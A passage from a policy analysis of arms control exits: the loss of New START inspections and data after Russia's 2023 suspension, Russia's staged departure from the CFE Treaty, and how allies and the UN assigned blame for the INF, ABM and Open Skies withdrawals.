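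The argument that satellites could replace the flights is weaker for the allies, most of which have no observation satellites. By 2020, commercial images were good enough for private analysts to follow building work at individual Russian missile silos, so George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, overstated the case when he called Open Skies the allies' "only means" of easing their security concerns. A small government can buy the same pictures or ask Washington for better ones, but Bell and Wier point out that many poorer allies would dislike depending on American intelligence. Russia could also dismiss a purchased picture more easily than one taken by a crew it had admitted, with a camera it had inspected.

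The satellite argument therefore holds up fairly well for what the United States can see, but it does not cover the loss of evidence that both sides accept. Most of that loss fell on the allies, and L was probably small for the United States.

### Inspections, notifications and data under New START

New START took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot see how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty's verification rules covered warhead counts.

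Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged detailed databases of their forces every March and September, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between exchanges, each notified the other whenever a missile or launcher changed location or status, such as when a missile went into storage. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*, they exchanged 19,852 notifications between February 2011 and 2020, or about six a day. They also shared telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight, from an agreed number of test launches.

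Inspectors then checked the data. Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year, and both used all 18 in 2011, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, a 2012 State Department statement. Up to ten of these could be at bases with deployed missiles. There the host declared the number of warheads on each deployed missile, and the inspectors chose one missile to check.

One missile per visit may seem too few, but the chance of catching a false declaration adds up. Suppose a country puts extra warheads on a share f of its missiles and declares the old numbers. If inspectors check n missiles at random, the chance that they find at least one false declaration is

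**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If one missile in five carries extra warheads, ten checks a year have about an 89 per cent chance of exposing the cheating within a year. If one in twenty does, the chance is 40 per cent after one year and 79 per cent after three. A government planning a large breach would therefore expect inspectors to find it. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) also credits the inspections with deterring false declarations.

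### Suspension and expiry

The two governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but in August Russia refused to accept one. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, and a week later it stopped sending data and notifications. It promised to keep to the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, stayed in the treaty and withheld its own information in stages. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes these steps as proportionate and reversible.

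| What ended | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | March 2020 | Pandemic; Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 |
| Russian data and notifications | 28 February 2023 | Russia's suspension |
| American data | 30 March 2023 | Reply to the suspension |
| American notifications, visas for Russian inspectors, telemetry | 1 June 2023 | Reply to the suspension |
| Legal limits on warheads and launchers | 5 February 2026 | Expiry |
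| Ban on interfering with the satellites that checked compliance | 5 February 2026 | Expiry |

New START allowed only one extension, of five years, which the two countries had used in 2021, so it would have expired in February 2026 even if both had fully complied. The suspension therefore deprived each side of six data updates, from March 2023 to September 2025, and about three years of notifications. Inspections had already stopped, but the suspension ended any prospect of resuming them.

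Some exchanges survived because they rest on other agreements. The United States and Russia still notify each other of long-range missile launches and major nuclear exercises under accords from 1988 and 1989. Losing the rule against interfering with satellites may be more dangerous than its place in the table suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) points out that if a warning satellite suddenly stops working, analysts could now suspect that an attack has begun.

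Since New START expired, Russia has said that it will keep to the old limits for as long as the United States does. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump wanted a new treaty instead. Neither country can send inspectors to check whether the other is staying within the limits.

### Estimates of Russia's forces

Russia last declared its forces as of 1 September 2022, when it had 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In its 2025 report the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had made no large-scale breach in 2024, but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit for part of the year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this judgement rested on satellites and other intelligence. Without the treaty's data, American intelligence could therefore still rule out a large breach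 but not a small one. The department did not conclude that Russia's non-compliance threatened American security.

Public estimates are less precise. Kristensen and colleagues estimated about 892 warheads on Russia's land-based missiles and 704 on its submarines in March 2026. Adding one warhead for each of some 60 bombers, as the treaty did, brings the total to about 1,650, or 100 above the old limit. Yet they believe that Russia has stayed within it. Their estimate assumes three warheads on each of about 200 Yars missiles, according to the notes to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). At two per missile, the total would be about 1,450, well inside the limit.

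The notes also assume that Russia's 40 old Voevoda missiles, which can carry ten warheads each, now carry five. The 40 include a regiment that the same team had not counted as active the year before. While New START's data exchanges continued, analysts could check such guesses against Russia's declared total, and an estimate 100 warheads too high would have shown up within six months.

Russian statements are a poor substitute for the data exchanged under New START. In December 2025 the commander of Russia's missile forces announced that crews had loaded the last Yars missile into its silo at Kozelsk, south-west of Moscow. Satellite images from March 2026 showed two silos there where construction had not begun. Under the treaty, Russia would have notified the US government each time a missile went into a silo.

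In March 2026 the US military command responsible for nuclear forces estimated Russia's total stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, and Kristensen and colleagues raised their own estimate to 4,400. The change mainly concerned short-range weapons, which New START never covered, so the suspension does not explain most of it.

### Who lost more

Russia gave up as many data updates as the United States did, but it can learn more from public sources. The United States kept publishing its own totals after it stopped sending the full database. In January 2024 it reported 1,419 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*. Congress also debates American nuclear programmes and their budgets in public. Russia has published no totals since 2022 and has cut off foreign access to several websites that analysts used. Kristensen and colleagues have less confidence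 in their estimates for Russia than in those for the United States, Britain or France.

Russia's conduct suggests it valued the inspections less. From June 2022, the United States was ready to receive Russian inspectors, but Russia had not asked to send any since February 2020. Russia may also have sent none because doing so would have made it harder to refuse American inspectors.

The United States has better satellites, which offsets some of this loss. But satellites are least useful for counting warheads inside missiles, and the State Department called the treaty's measures "uniquely valuable" for that purpose. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that inspections had helped American intelligence understand Russia's forces and had helped the Russians understand American forces. Both countries lost information because of the suspension, and the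 United States probably lost somewhat more.

Poor information can also cost money. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, expects intelligence estimates to become ranges and commanders to "ask for more stuff" to be safe. Those ranges could be very wide, because Russia could deploy up to 60 per cent more warheads from storage. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) cites an estimate that American nuclear forces could cost over $95 billion a year. If uncertainty raised that by 1 per cent, the United States would spend nearly $1 billion more a year.

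This loss should grow with time. An estimate made in 2023 could start from a declaration six months old, while one made in late 2026 has to start from figures more than four years old. A new treaty would not immediately restore the old level of knowledge. Elliott says that experienced officials used to train the next generation and that this "train has been broken", though he thinks the two countries could rebuild it.

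## Russia's departure from the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, 2007 to 2023

Russia left the CFE Treaty in stages. In December 2007 it suspended the treaty and stopped sharing data on its tanks and artillery, fifteen years before it stopped sharing data on its nuclear warheads. It quit the members' consultative group in 2015 and formally withdrew from the treaty in November 2023. NATO's members also responded in stages, so most of Russia's losses came years after the steps that caused them.

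### What the treaty limited

NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the treaty in November 1990 to keep either alliance from massing forces for a surprise attack. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 heavy artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*. The alliances divided these totals among their members, and eight successor states later split the Soviet share.

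The treaty also limited where members could station ground weapons. The tightest limits applied in the centre of Europe, and special limits covered the northern and southern flanks, from Norway to Türkiye. After the Soviet Union broke up, the flank limits covered only parts of Russia and Ukraine, making them the only members with limits on where they could station weapons inside their own borders. In 1996 the members shrank Russia's flank zone, but Russia exceeded the new limits too, largely because of its wars in Chechnya.

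Every year each member reported the number, type and location of its weapons, and other members sent inspectors to check, carrying out some 6,000 inspections by the end of 2008. Members destroyed more than 72,000 weapons under the treaty by the usual count, though Graef notes in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* that estimates start at 50,000, depending on the period. A separate agreement in 1992 limited troop numbers, but it was politically, not legally, binding.

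### The quarrel over the adapted treaty

The original treaty limited the weapons of two alliances, one of which dissolved in 1991. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their weapons still counted towards the eastern group's total. That November the treaty's members signed an adapted version in Istanbul, which replaced the alliance totals with national and territorial ceilings, required the host country's consent for any foreign deployment, and allowed new states to join. At the same summit Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova.

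Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan ratified the adapted treaty. NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia kept its promises, which Russia considered political pledges with no legal link to the treaty. Russia handed over its main bases in Georgia in 2007. In early 2008 it still had about 200 troops in Georgia and 1,200 in Moldova, all in separatist regions, according to *Russia Unflinching on CFE Treaty Suspension* (Boese, 2008).

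NATO's refusal gave Georgia and Moldova some support, but it also prolonged one of Russia's main complaints. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had joined NATO in 2004 without any limits on their weapons, because the original treaty had no procedure for admitting new members. All four had promised to join the adapted version once it took effect.

### Suspension in 2007

Putin signed a decree on 13 July 2007 suspending the treaty, and it took effect on 12 December. The treaty provides for withdrawal but does not mention suspension. Russia argued that the right to leave a treaty includes the lesser right to suspend it. Six NATO members objected, according to the Dutch government, which keeps the treaty's records (Verdragenbank's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*). Britain and Türkiye reserved the right to treat the suspension as a material breach.

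From then on Russia sent no detailed data and refused all inspections, although it said it planned no large build-up on its borders. NATO's members kept to the weapons limits and went on sending Russia their own data. Putin's decree announcing the suspension had already brought Russia a better offer, much as North Korea had gained from its first notice of withdrawal from the NPT. In the autumn of 2007, before the suspension took effect, the United States and its allies proposed "parallel actions", under which NATO's members would start ratifying the adapted treaty while Russia carried out the rest of its promises on Georgia and Moldova. They had previously insisted that Russia finish first. NATO repeated the offer in March 2008, but Russia did not accept it, and its war with Georgia that August ended discussion of the adapted treaty for the time being.

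Lachowski (2008), in *Conventional arms control*, points to one possible early setback for Russia. In November 2007, shortly after Russia's parliament voted for the suspension, news emerged that the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, had halted planned cuts to American troops in Europe. Lachowski considers the timing significant, but it does not by itself show that the vote caused the decision.

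The suspension may also have harmed Armenia, a Russian ally. Armenia's rival Azerbaijan cited it as a reason it could not fully comply with the treaty. Azerbaijan was already over its limits for tanks and artillery, and the excess grew to more than 300 weapons by January 2010. It was rearming anyway because of its dispute with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, so it probably used the suspension mainly as an excuse.

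### NATO's delayed response

NATO's members waited almost four years before suspending any of their duties towards Russia. The Obama administration wanted better relations with Moscow, and in 2010 all 30 members of the treaty and six other NATO countries began talks on a new framework. The talks stalled in mid-2011 because Russia would not accept the principle of host-country consent or return to the original treaty.

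On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop sending Russia data and notifications and stop accepting Russian inspections. Other NATO members did the same. Britain said it hoped this would encourage Russia to comply again. All of them kept to the weapons limits and carried out the treaty in full towards every other treaty member. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation* (2011) reported this of the United States.

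Russia kept attending the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna, where members discussed compliance disputes. It left in March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea, and asked Belarus to represent it there, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced*. The Russian representative said this completed the departure Russia had announced in 2007.

Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023. On 7 November, the day the withdrawal took effect, NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary". They suspended it rather than withdrawing so that they could resume it later, and probably also because they could not agree to leave. The American suspension took effect a month later and the German one in April 2024. By the summer of 2026, 26 of the 29 remaining members had suspended the treaty, including Belarus and Kazakhstan.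 Armenia and Azerbaijan had not, and Ukraine had stopped implementing it without formal notice when Russia invaded in February 2022. In September 2026 Ukraine suspended the 1996 agreement on flank limits (Militarnyi's *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under Treaty on Conventional Armaments* (2026)).

NATO said its members could not go on observing the treaty while Russia did not, but they had done so since 2007, so this cannot fully explain the timing. Just Security's *The CFE Treaty's Demise and the OSCE* argues that Belarus was the deciding factor. As a party to the treaty, Belarus received the allies' data every year, and many officials suspected it passed them to Moscow. In June 2022, four months after Russia used Belarusian territory to invade Ukraine, Belarus said it was ready to resume inspections. The allies had no clear legal ground for refusing its inspectors, and suspending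 the treaty removed the problem.

### Inspections and data lost

| Step | What Russia stopped doing | How NATO's members responded | What Russia lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension, December 2007 | Sending data and accepting inspections | Objected, but kept sending data | Inspections of NATO forces, by its own choice |
| NATO's halt, November 2011 | Nothing new | Stopped sending data and accepting inspections | Direct access to NATO's data |
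| Departure from the consultative group, March 2015 | Attending meetings | Continued without Russia | Its own seat in the forum |
| Withdrawal, November 2023 | Formal membership | Suspended the treaty | Limits on NATO's forces, and any data it got through Belarus |

Between December 2007 and November 2010, Russia refused 90 inspections requested by the United States and its allies, according to the U.S. State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011). That is about 30 a year. If the allies had inspected Russia at that rate until it withdrew, they would have made more than 450 visits. The number would probably have been lower because the pandemic interrupted inspections from 2020. The inspections Russia gave up in other countries are harder to count because it stopped requesting them.

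The treaty's members exchanged data each December. Before it withdrew, Russia missed 16 of these exchanges, from 2007 to 2022. NATO's members began withholding their data from Russia in 2011, so from 2007 to 2010 Russia received detailed figures on NATO's forces and gave only summary totals in return.

Other agreements partly made up for the loss. Under the Vienna Document, a set of politically binding measures to build confidence between European states, Russia continued to exchange data and receive some inspections until 2022. NATO members used those data to track changes in Russian forces before the invasion of Ukraine. Open Skies flights over Russia continued for most of that period.

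Russia may have lost even less information than these figures suggest. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why the West Should Stick with Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (2023) says there can be little doubt about how closely Belarus and Russia cooperate, although the treaty forbade Belarus to pass on the data. If Belarus passed it on anyway, Russia continued to see NATO's data after 2011, until individual allies cut Belarus off in 2022 and 2023 and the rest suspended the treaty. Both countries have reasons to keep any such transfers secret, so their extent is unknown.

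### Freedom on the flanks

Russia gained little from the removal of the overall ceilings. In January 2007 it had 23,266 weapons of the kinds the treaty covered, below its limit of 28,216. By 2023 it had also lost a lot of equipment in Ukraine, which may keep it below the old limits for years. The limits on where it could station those weapons mattered more. Russia wanted the flank limits abolished because they restricted its forces in the Caucasus and near Norway. But it had been breaking them since the 1990s, so suspending the treaty mainly freed it from yearly arguments about them and from inspectors who could document the excess.

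In *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a doctoral dissertation based largely on Russian sources, Wilcox (2020) concludes that NATO's enlargement was a major Russian complaint. But Wilcox argues that Russia finally abandoned the treaty to keep its dominance over neighbouring countries, increasingly by using its armed forces there. The treaty forbade members to station forces in another member's territory without its consent. Georgia and Ukraine were both members, but Russia kept troops in two regions of Georgia after the 2008 war and seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014.

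It is hard to say how much freedom the suspension itself gave Russia. A government willing to invade a neighbour would probably also have broken the treaty's rule against stationing troops in another member country without its consent, and Russia already had troops in Georgia and Moldova against their governments' wishes while it was still implementing the treaty. Secrecy was a more definite benefit, because foreign inspectors could no longer use the treaty to visit bases near Georgia or Ukraine.

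### Lost limits on NATO

In January 2007 the 22 NATO countries in the treaty had 61,281 weapons of the kinds it limited, about 2.6 times as many as Russia. The treaty allowed them 101,697, so they could have added about 40,000, two-thirds of what they had. That year the Russian analyst A. A. Khramchikhin warned that without the treaty NATO could, if it chose, outnumber Russia by 10 or 15 to one.

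NATO countries had not built their forces up to the treaty's limits. In 2023 the treaty would have let Germany keep more than 4,000 tanks, but Germany had fewer than 350. The United States could have based 784 combat aircraft in Europe, but its air command for Europe and Africa had only 217 aircraft of all kinds. Because the limits were so far above NATO's actual forces, they gave Russia little protection, and Russia lost little when they ended.

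Poland may be the exception. The 1992 agreement on troop numbers limited its land-based forces to 234,000 people, and it plans an army of 300,000 by 2035. That figure includes 50,000 part-time territorial troops, but the plan exceeds the limit by 16,000 even without them. Rosa Hernández reports in *Allies Ponder the Future of the CFE Treaty* (2023) that a Belarusian defence official complained about this in August 2023 and accused Western leaders of staying silent. Poland also had a limit of 1,730 tanks, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute noted that Poland planned to buy over 1,200 American and South Korean combat vehicles.

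Russia can no longer invoke those limits as a member, but staying would probably not have preserved them. Belarus remained in the treaty, yet Poland stopped applying parts of it to Belarus in March 2023 because Belarus had helped Russia invade Ukraine. Russia led the invasion, so it could hardly have expected better treatment. The troop limit was also not legally binding, so Poland could have exceeded it without breaching a treaty.

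The withdrawal gave NATO more freedom near Russia's borders. Sullivan (2023), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that suspending the treaty would remove restrictions on the allies' planning, deployments and exercises. The Arms Control Association adds that it gave them more flexibility to station forces in Romania and Bulgaria, on NATO's southern flank. A few months earlier, a senior State Department official had told Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*, that Russia's actions "change nothing on the ground". That was accurate for Russia's forces, which had been outside the treaty's controls since 2007, but less accurate for NATO's, because Russia's exit gave the allies grounds to drop limits they had observed for sixteen years.

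The delay made this loss matter much less to Russia. With the annual discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a loss that begins after sixteen years counts for less than a fifth of an immediate one. The loss from NATO's halt in 2011, which came after four years, would count for about two-thirds.

NATO's members also lost verified information about Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova when they suspended the treaty towards everyone. Some planned to continue inspections with willing partners, partly to keep their inspectors in practice.

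### No sanctions for leaving

No government imposed economic sanctions on Russia for suspending the treaty in 2007 or for leaving it in 2023. The State Department's 2011 report lists only diplomatic Western responses to the suspension: objections, public statements, high-level meetings and the appointment of an American special envoy. The department also judged that none of the members' compliance problems was militarily significant to the United States or to NATO as a whole, which helps to explain the restraint. NATO and Sullivan announced no sanctions in their November 2023 statements either.

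The European Union and the United States imposed sanctions in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and greatly expanded them in 2022, after the full-scale invasion. By 2014 Russia had been refusing inspections for more than six years, and the 2022 sanctions came before it gave notice of withdrawal. The evidence from 2007 is stronger than the evidence from 2023 because Western governments were free to punish Russia in 2007 and chose not to. By 2023 they had already sanctioned so much of its economy that a further penalty for leaving the treaty would have been hard to detect.

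Losing the forum and the treaty's structure may hurt Russia more if it ever wants limits on the forces now gathering along its borders. In November 2026 European diplomats told the Financial Times that they were ready to discuss reviving agreements to prevent military conflict, including limits on missile deployments, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026). On 5 December Yulia Zhdanova, who heads a Russian negotiating delegation, said that talks with the West on conventional arms were not viable until they addressed the root causes of the security crisis (Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026)).

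## Official statements and votes: who was blamed for each exit

Governments often impose no sanctions on a state that leaves an arms control treaty, as when Russia left the CFE Treaty, so official statements and UN votes are an obvious place to look for damage to its reputation. American allies blamed Russia for the end of the INF Treaty. They criticised the United States politely for leaving the Open Skies Treaty and hardly at all for leaving the ABM Treaty.

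### Blame for the end of the INF Treaty

On 4 December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers concluded that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the treaty. They "strongly" supported the American finding of material breach and said that it was now up to Russia to preserve the treaty (*NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*, UK government text). Their conclusion may have been partly a bargain. *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty*, in The Moscow Times, presents it as their side of an exchange, after Germany and other allies had pressed Pompeo to give diplomacy a last chance.

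When the United States announced in February 2019 that it would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the NATO allies declared that they "fully support this action" (*Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, 2019). They said Russia would bear "sole responsibility" for the end of the treaty unless it verifiably destroyed all its 9M729 systems within six months. They repeated the charge on 2 August, when the withdrawal took effect.

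Russia tried to win support at the UN instead. In October 2018 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 55 to 31, with 54 abstentions, against considering a Russian resolution backing the treaty. A Russian official, Andrei Belousov, said he did not understand the result because most of the abstaining countries were active supporters of disarmament, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer (*Russia loses in vote to criticize US leaving missile treaty*).

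On 21 December the full Assembly voted on a Russian draft that called on both countries to comply with the treaty and resume talks. It lost by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Rejects Resolution Calling for Strengthening Russian-United States Compliance*. At the United States' request, the Assembly had agreed that the draft needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. For the draft to pass, Russia would have had to persuade 49 of the 78 abstaining countries to vote for it.

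The EU countries, Japan, Türkiye, Israel and Ukraine voted against the draft resolution on the INF Treaty, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. China, Iran, Syria, Russia's military allies and several Latin American countries voted for it. But the votes do not reliably show whom governments blamed. New Zealand valued the treaty but voted against the draft because it thought the text avoided the question of compliance. Argentina and Peru abstained because they considered the treaty a matter for its two parties. Malaysia's representative said his country could not judge whether a violation had occurred. China opposed any unilateral withdrawal. Only Iran's representative connected the American decision to leave the INF Treaty with other American exits, including its exit from the Iran nuclear agreement.

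Russia's Foreign Ministry saw the UN vote as a defeat. CGTN's *Russia blasts UN rejection of resolution supporting INF Treaty* quotes the ministry's complaint that these countries "de facto gave their blessings to Washington".

### Quiet acceptance of the ABM exit

Russia had done much better at the UN when it defended the ABM Treaty. In November 2000 its resolution supporting the treaty, co-sponsored by Belarus and China, passed by 88 votes to 5 with 66 abstentions. A year later the vote was 82 to 5 with 62 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Preservation of and compliance with the Treaty* (2001). Russia won 94 per cent of the votes cast in 2001, compared with 48 per cent in 2018. The accusation of Russian cheating probably explains much of the difference, since the United States made no such charge about the ABM Treaty. The 2001 vote also came two weeks before the United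 States gave notice of withdrawal, so governments could support the treaty without condemning an actual departure.

Few governments condemned the American notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. France and Germany had urged President Bush to keep the treaty, while Britain, Italy and Spain were more sympathetic to his plans, according to DW's *Mixed Reactions to U.S. ABM Pullout* (2001). With its members divided, NATO avoided passing judgement and welcomed the American pledge to work with Moscow. France said that it "formally takes note" of the decision and asked for binding international rules. A German spokesman, quoted by Energy Daily, called the decision "an opportunity to reduce the strategic nuclear threat", though Germany would have preferred to renegotiate the treaty.

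Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* quotes a European diplomat who said the allies' quiet reaction reflected "resignation in the face of facts" rather than support on substance.

China had objected to American missile defences more than any country except Russia, but it said little about the withdrawal. Its Foreign Ministry expressed concern and hoped that Washington would consider the views of the majority of nations. President Jiang Zemin told Bush and Putin by telephone that maintaining arms control was important, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, December 13*. In the same collection, Sweden's foreign minister, Anna Lindh, warned that American missile defence could start an arms race, but said it was unacceptable for China to use the American plans to justify its own arms programmes.

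Putin called the US decision to leave the treaty "mistaken" and revealed that he had rejected "insistent" American proposals to leave it jointly. The US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, admitted that the two governments had spent most of the year on that idea. A joint exit would have made Russia equally responsible for ending the treaty. By refusing, Putin left the responsibility with the United States and could cite the exit as a grievance for years.

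### European regret over Open Skies

On 22 May 2020, the day after Trump announced the US exit from Open Skies, twelve European foreign ministries issued a joint statement regretting the decision (German Foreign Office, *Statement of the Foreign Ministries*, 2020). They said they shared US concerns about how Russia was carrying out the treaty, but promised to stay in it and keep pressing Russia to lift its restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad. Britain and Poland did not sign, but Heiko Maas, the German foreign minister, said both had repeatedly told Washington that the difficulties with Russia "did not justify" leaving (AFP, *Germany urges US to 'reconsider' Open Skies treaty pull-out*, 2020). Norway did not sign either, though its foreign minister was also disappointed.

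The EU's High Representative for foreign policy went further, saying that withdrawal was not the way to deal with another party's failure to comply and asking the United States to reconsider. This is the clearest allied criticism of any of the three American exits. It fits Schmidt's theory that a treaty's members react more strongly than outsiders. The Europeans were members of Open Skies and used its flights, whereas the INF Treaty in practice limited only the United States and Russia. European governments expressed regret but imposed no penalty.

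### How Russia mirrors an exit

Russia's mirrored exits usually start with a step by the United States. Russia announces what it presents as an equal reply, offers to reverse it on certain conditions, and completes its exit when the other side refuses them. Four cases follow this pattern to different degrees:

| Agreement | American step that Russia cited | Russia's reply | Russia's condition or promise |
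|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Suspension, February 2019 | Suspension the next day | Talks if the United States returned to compliance |
| Open Skies | Exit, November 2020 | Notice of exit, June 2021 | Guarantees from the other members, then an American return |
| Nuclear test ban | Failure to ratify since signing in 1996 | Revoked its ratification, November 2023 | No test unless the United States tested first |
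| Plutonium disposal | New disposal method; sanctions | Suspension, October 2016; exit, October 2025 | An end to sanctions, compensation and fewer US forces in eastern Europe |

Putin announced Russia's suspension of the INF Treaty at a televised meeting with his foreign and defence ministers. He told them not to propose new talks, according to Reuters' *Putin Says Russia Suspends INF Nuclear Deal With U.S* (2019). The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called the policy "Reciprocity in everything, absolutely". In Interfax's *Russia showed absolute openness to save INF Treaty*, he said that the United States had budgeted for research on INF missiles, so Russia had too. The United States had demanded that Russia destroy its launchers and missiles, so Russia demanded that the United States destroy its launchers in Romania.

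The deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, offered "constructive dialogue" if the United States returned to compliance, but it did not. When the treaty ended, Russia offered a moratorium that covered missiles in the banned ranges only "should we acquire any", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 31*. This wording preserved Russia's denial that it already had such missiles. If NATO was right that the 9M729 violated the treaty, the two suspensions were equal only in form, because Russia was already in breach when it suspended.

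**Open Skies.** Russia first set conditions for the remaining members. On 12 November 2020, ten days before the American exit took effect, foreign minister Lavrov demanded written legal guarantees that they would not pass images of Russia to Washington or bar flights over American bases in Europe. The demand about images had some logic, since the United States might still have obtained them from its allies.

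Russia submitted a draft decision to the treaty's consultative commission, which was due to discuss it on 25 January 2021. According to Graef, however, Russia bypassed the commission on 22 December 2020 and asked the other members to accept the draft in legally binding form before 1 January. Sixteen European members refused on 30 December but remained willing to talk in the commission. On 15 January Russia announced that it would begin procedures to leave, arguing that the American exit had "destroyed the balance of interests" among the members.

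Russia then changed the condition. It would reconsider if the United States clearly signalled that it would return by the summer, but it would not accept a special procedure to make returning easier. President Biden's administration refused on 27 May, eight days after the lower house of the Russian parliament had approved the exit. Russia had issued a ten-day ultimatum over the new year holidays while talks were still scheduled, which suggests that it expected to be refused.

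**The test ban.** The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but has never taken effect, because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000. In October 2023 Putin proposed a "tit-for-tat response", and on 2 November he signed a law revoking the ratification (Kuramitsu 2023, *Russia 'Deratifies' Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The United States had taken no new step that called for a reply, and Putin was matching a position it had held for 27 years.

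Russia remains a signatory and promised to keep operating the 30 monitoring stations on its territory, so its decision harmed the treaty's prospects more than it changed Russia's conduct. The United States said the decision "needlessly endangers" the norm against testing, France "deplored" it, and the head of the treaty's organisation called it "deeply regrettable".

In a 2000 agreement, Russia and the United States each committed to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons-grade plutonium. A 2010 protocol required both to turn it into reactor fuel. The American fuel plant ran far over budget, and in 2016 the Obama administration decided to dilute the plutonium and bury it instead. Russia objected that buried plutonium could be recovered for weapons. The agreement allowed a change of method only with both parties' consent. Reif (2016), in *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement*, writes that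 formal talks had not begun because Moscow was waiting to see whether Congress would save the fuel plant.

Russia had its best legal complaint over the plutonium agreement, but most of its conditions for resuming the agreement had nothing to do with plutonium. When Putin suspended it on 3 October 2016, he asked the United States to lift its sanctions, compensate Russia for them, repeal a human rights law and reduce its forces in countries that had joined NATO after September 2000. In *The Ominous End of the Russia-U.S. Plutonium Agreement*, the Russian analyst Arbatov (2016) thought Putin "had a point" about the American change of plan, but that the Kremlin could not have expected Washington to accept the conditions.

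On 27 October 2025, Putin signed the law ending Russia's participation in its plutonium disposition agreement with the United States. The government's explanatory note, as quoted in Interfax's *Putin signs law on Russia's withdrawal from plutonium disposition agreement with U.S* (2025), stated that the United States had met none of the conditions. It cited Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Interfax reports that the agreement took effect in 2011, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) argues that it never did, because Russia never published its ratification law. Putin's 2016 pledge not to use this plutonium for weapons appears to remain in force. Russia gives up little by keeping the pledge, since both countries have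 more weapons-grade plutonium than they need.

### Who accepted Russia's account

Few American allies accepted Russia's account. The allies blamed Russia alone for the end of the INF Treaty, and the 16 European governments that rejected the Open Skies ultimatum included some that had regretted the American exit months earlier. When Russia gave notice in June 2021 that it would leave Open Skies, NATO urged it to reconsider and "return to full compliance", although the United States had left first. Poland had already expressed disappointment in January and complained that Russia lacked the will to cooperate, in the Polish Foreign Ministry's *Statement with regard to the Statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2021).

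Russia had more success among states outside the Western alliances, though less than it wanted. Many of them abstained in the December 2018 vote, which denied Russia a majority but also withheld support from the American position. Because the vote came before Russia mirrored the American suspension, it shows how appealing Russia's claim to be defending the treaty was, but not whether Russia's suspension changed anyone's mind.

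Putin made the INF announcement on television, so the Russian public was clearly one intended audience. The lower house approved the Open Skies exit unanimously. It passed the test-ban law 415 to 0, and the upper house passed it 156 to 0. But the Russian parliament rarely opposes Putin, so these votes are weak evidence of what ordinary Russians thought.

### Why words predict little

Governments risk little by making a statement, and sometimes they abandon it. As a candidate in May 2020, Biden condemned the US exit from the Open Skies Treaty and warned that it would increase the risk of conflict. In March 2021 his State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message". A foreign government that had relied on his earlier statement would have expected the United States to return.

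Threats are also an unreliable guide to how a state will respond. Before the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russian officials warned that its exit could bring down more than 30 other security agreements. Russia's immediate response in 2002 was to abandon START II, which had never taken effect. Putin's calm tone in 2001 was equally misleading, since he later presented new weapons as Russia's response.

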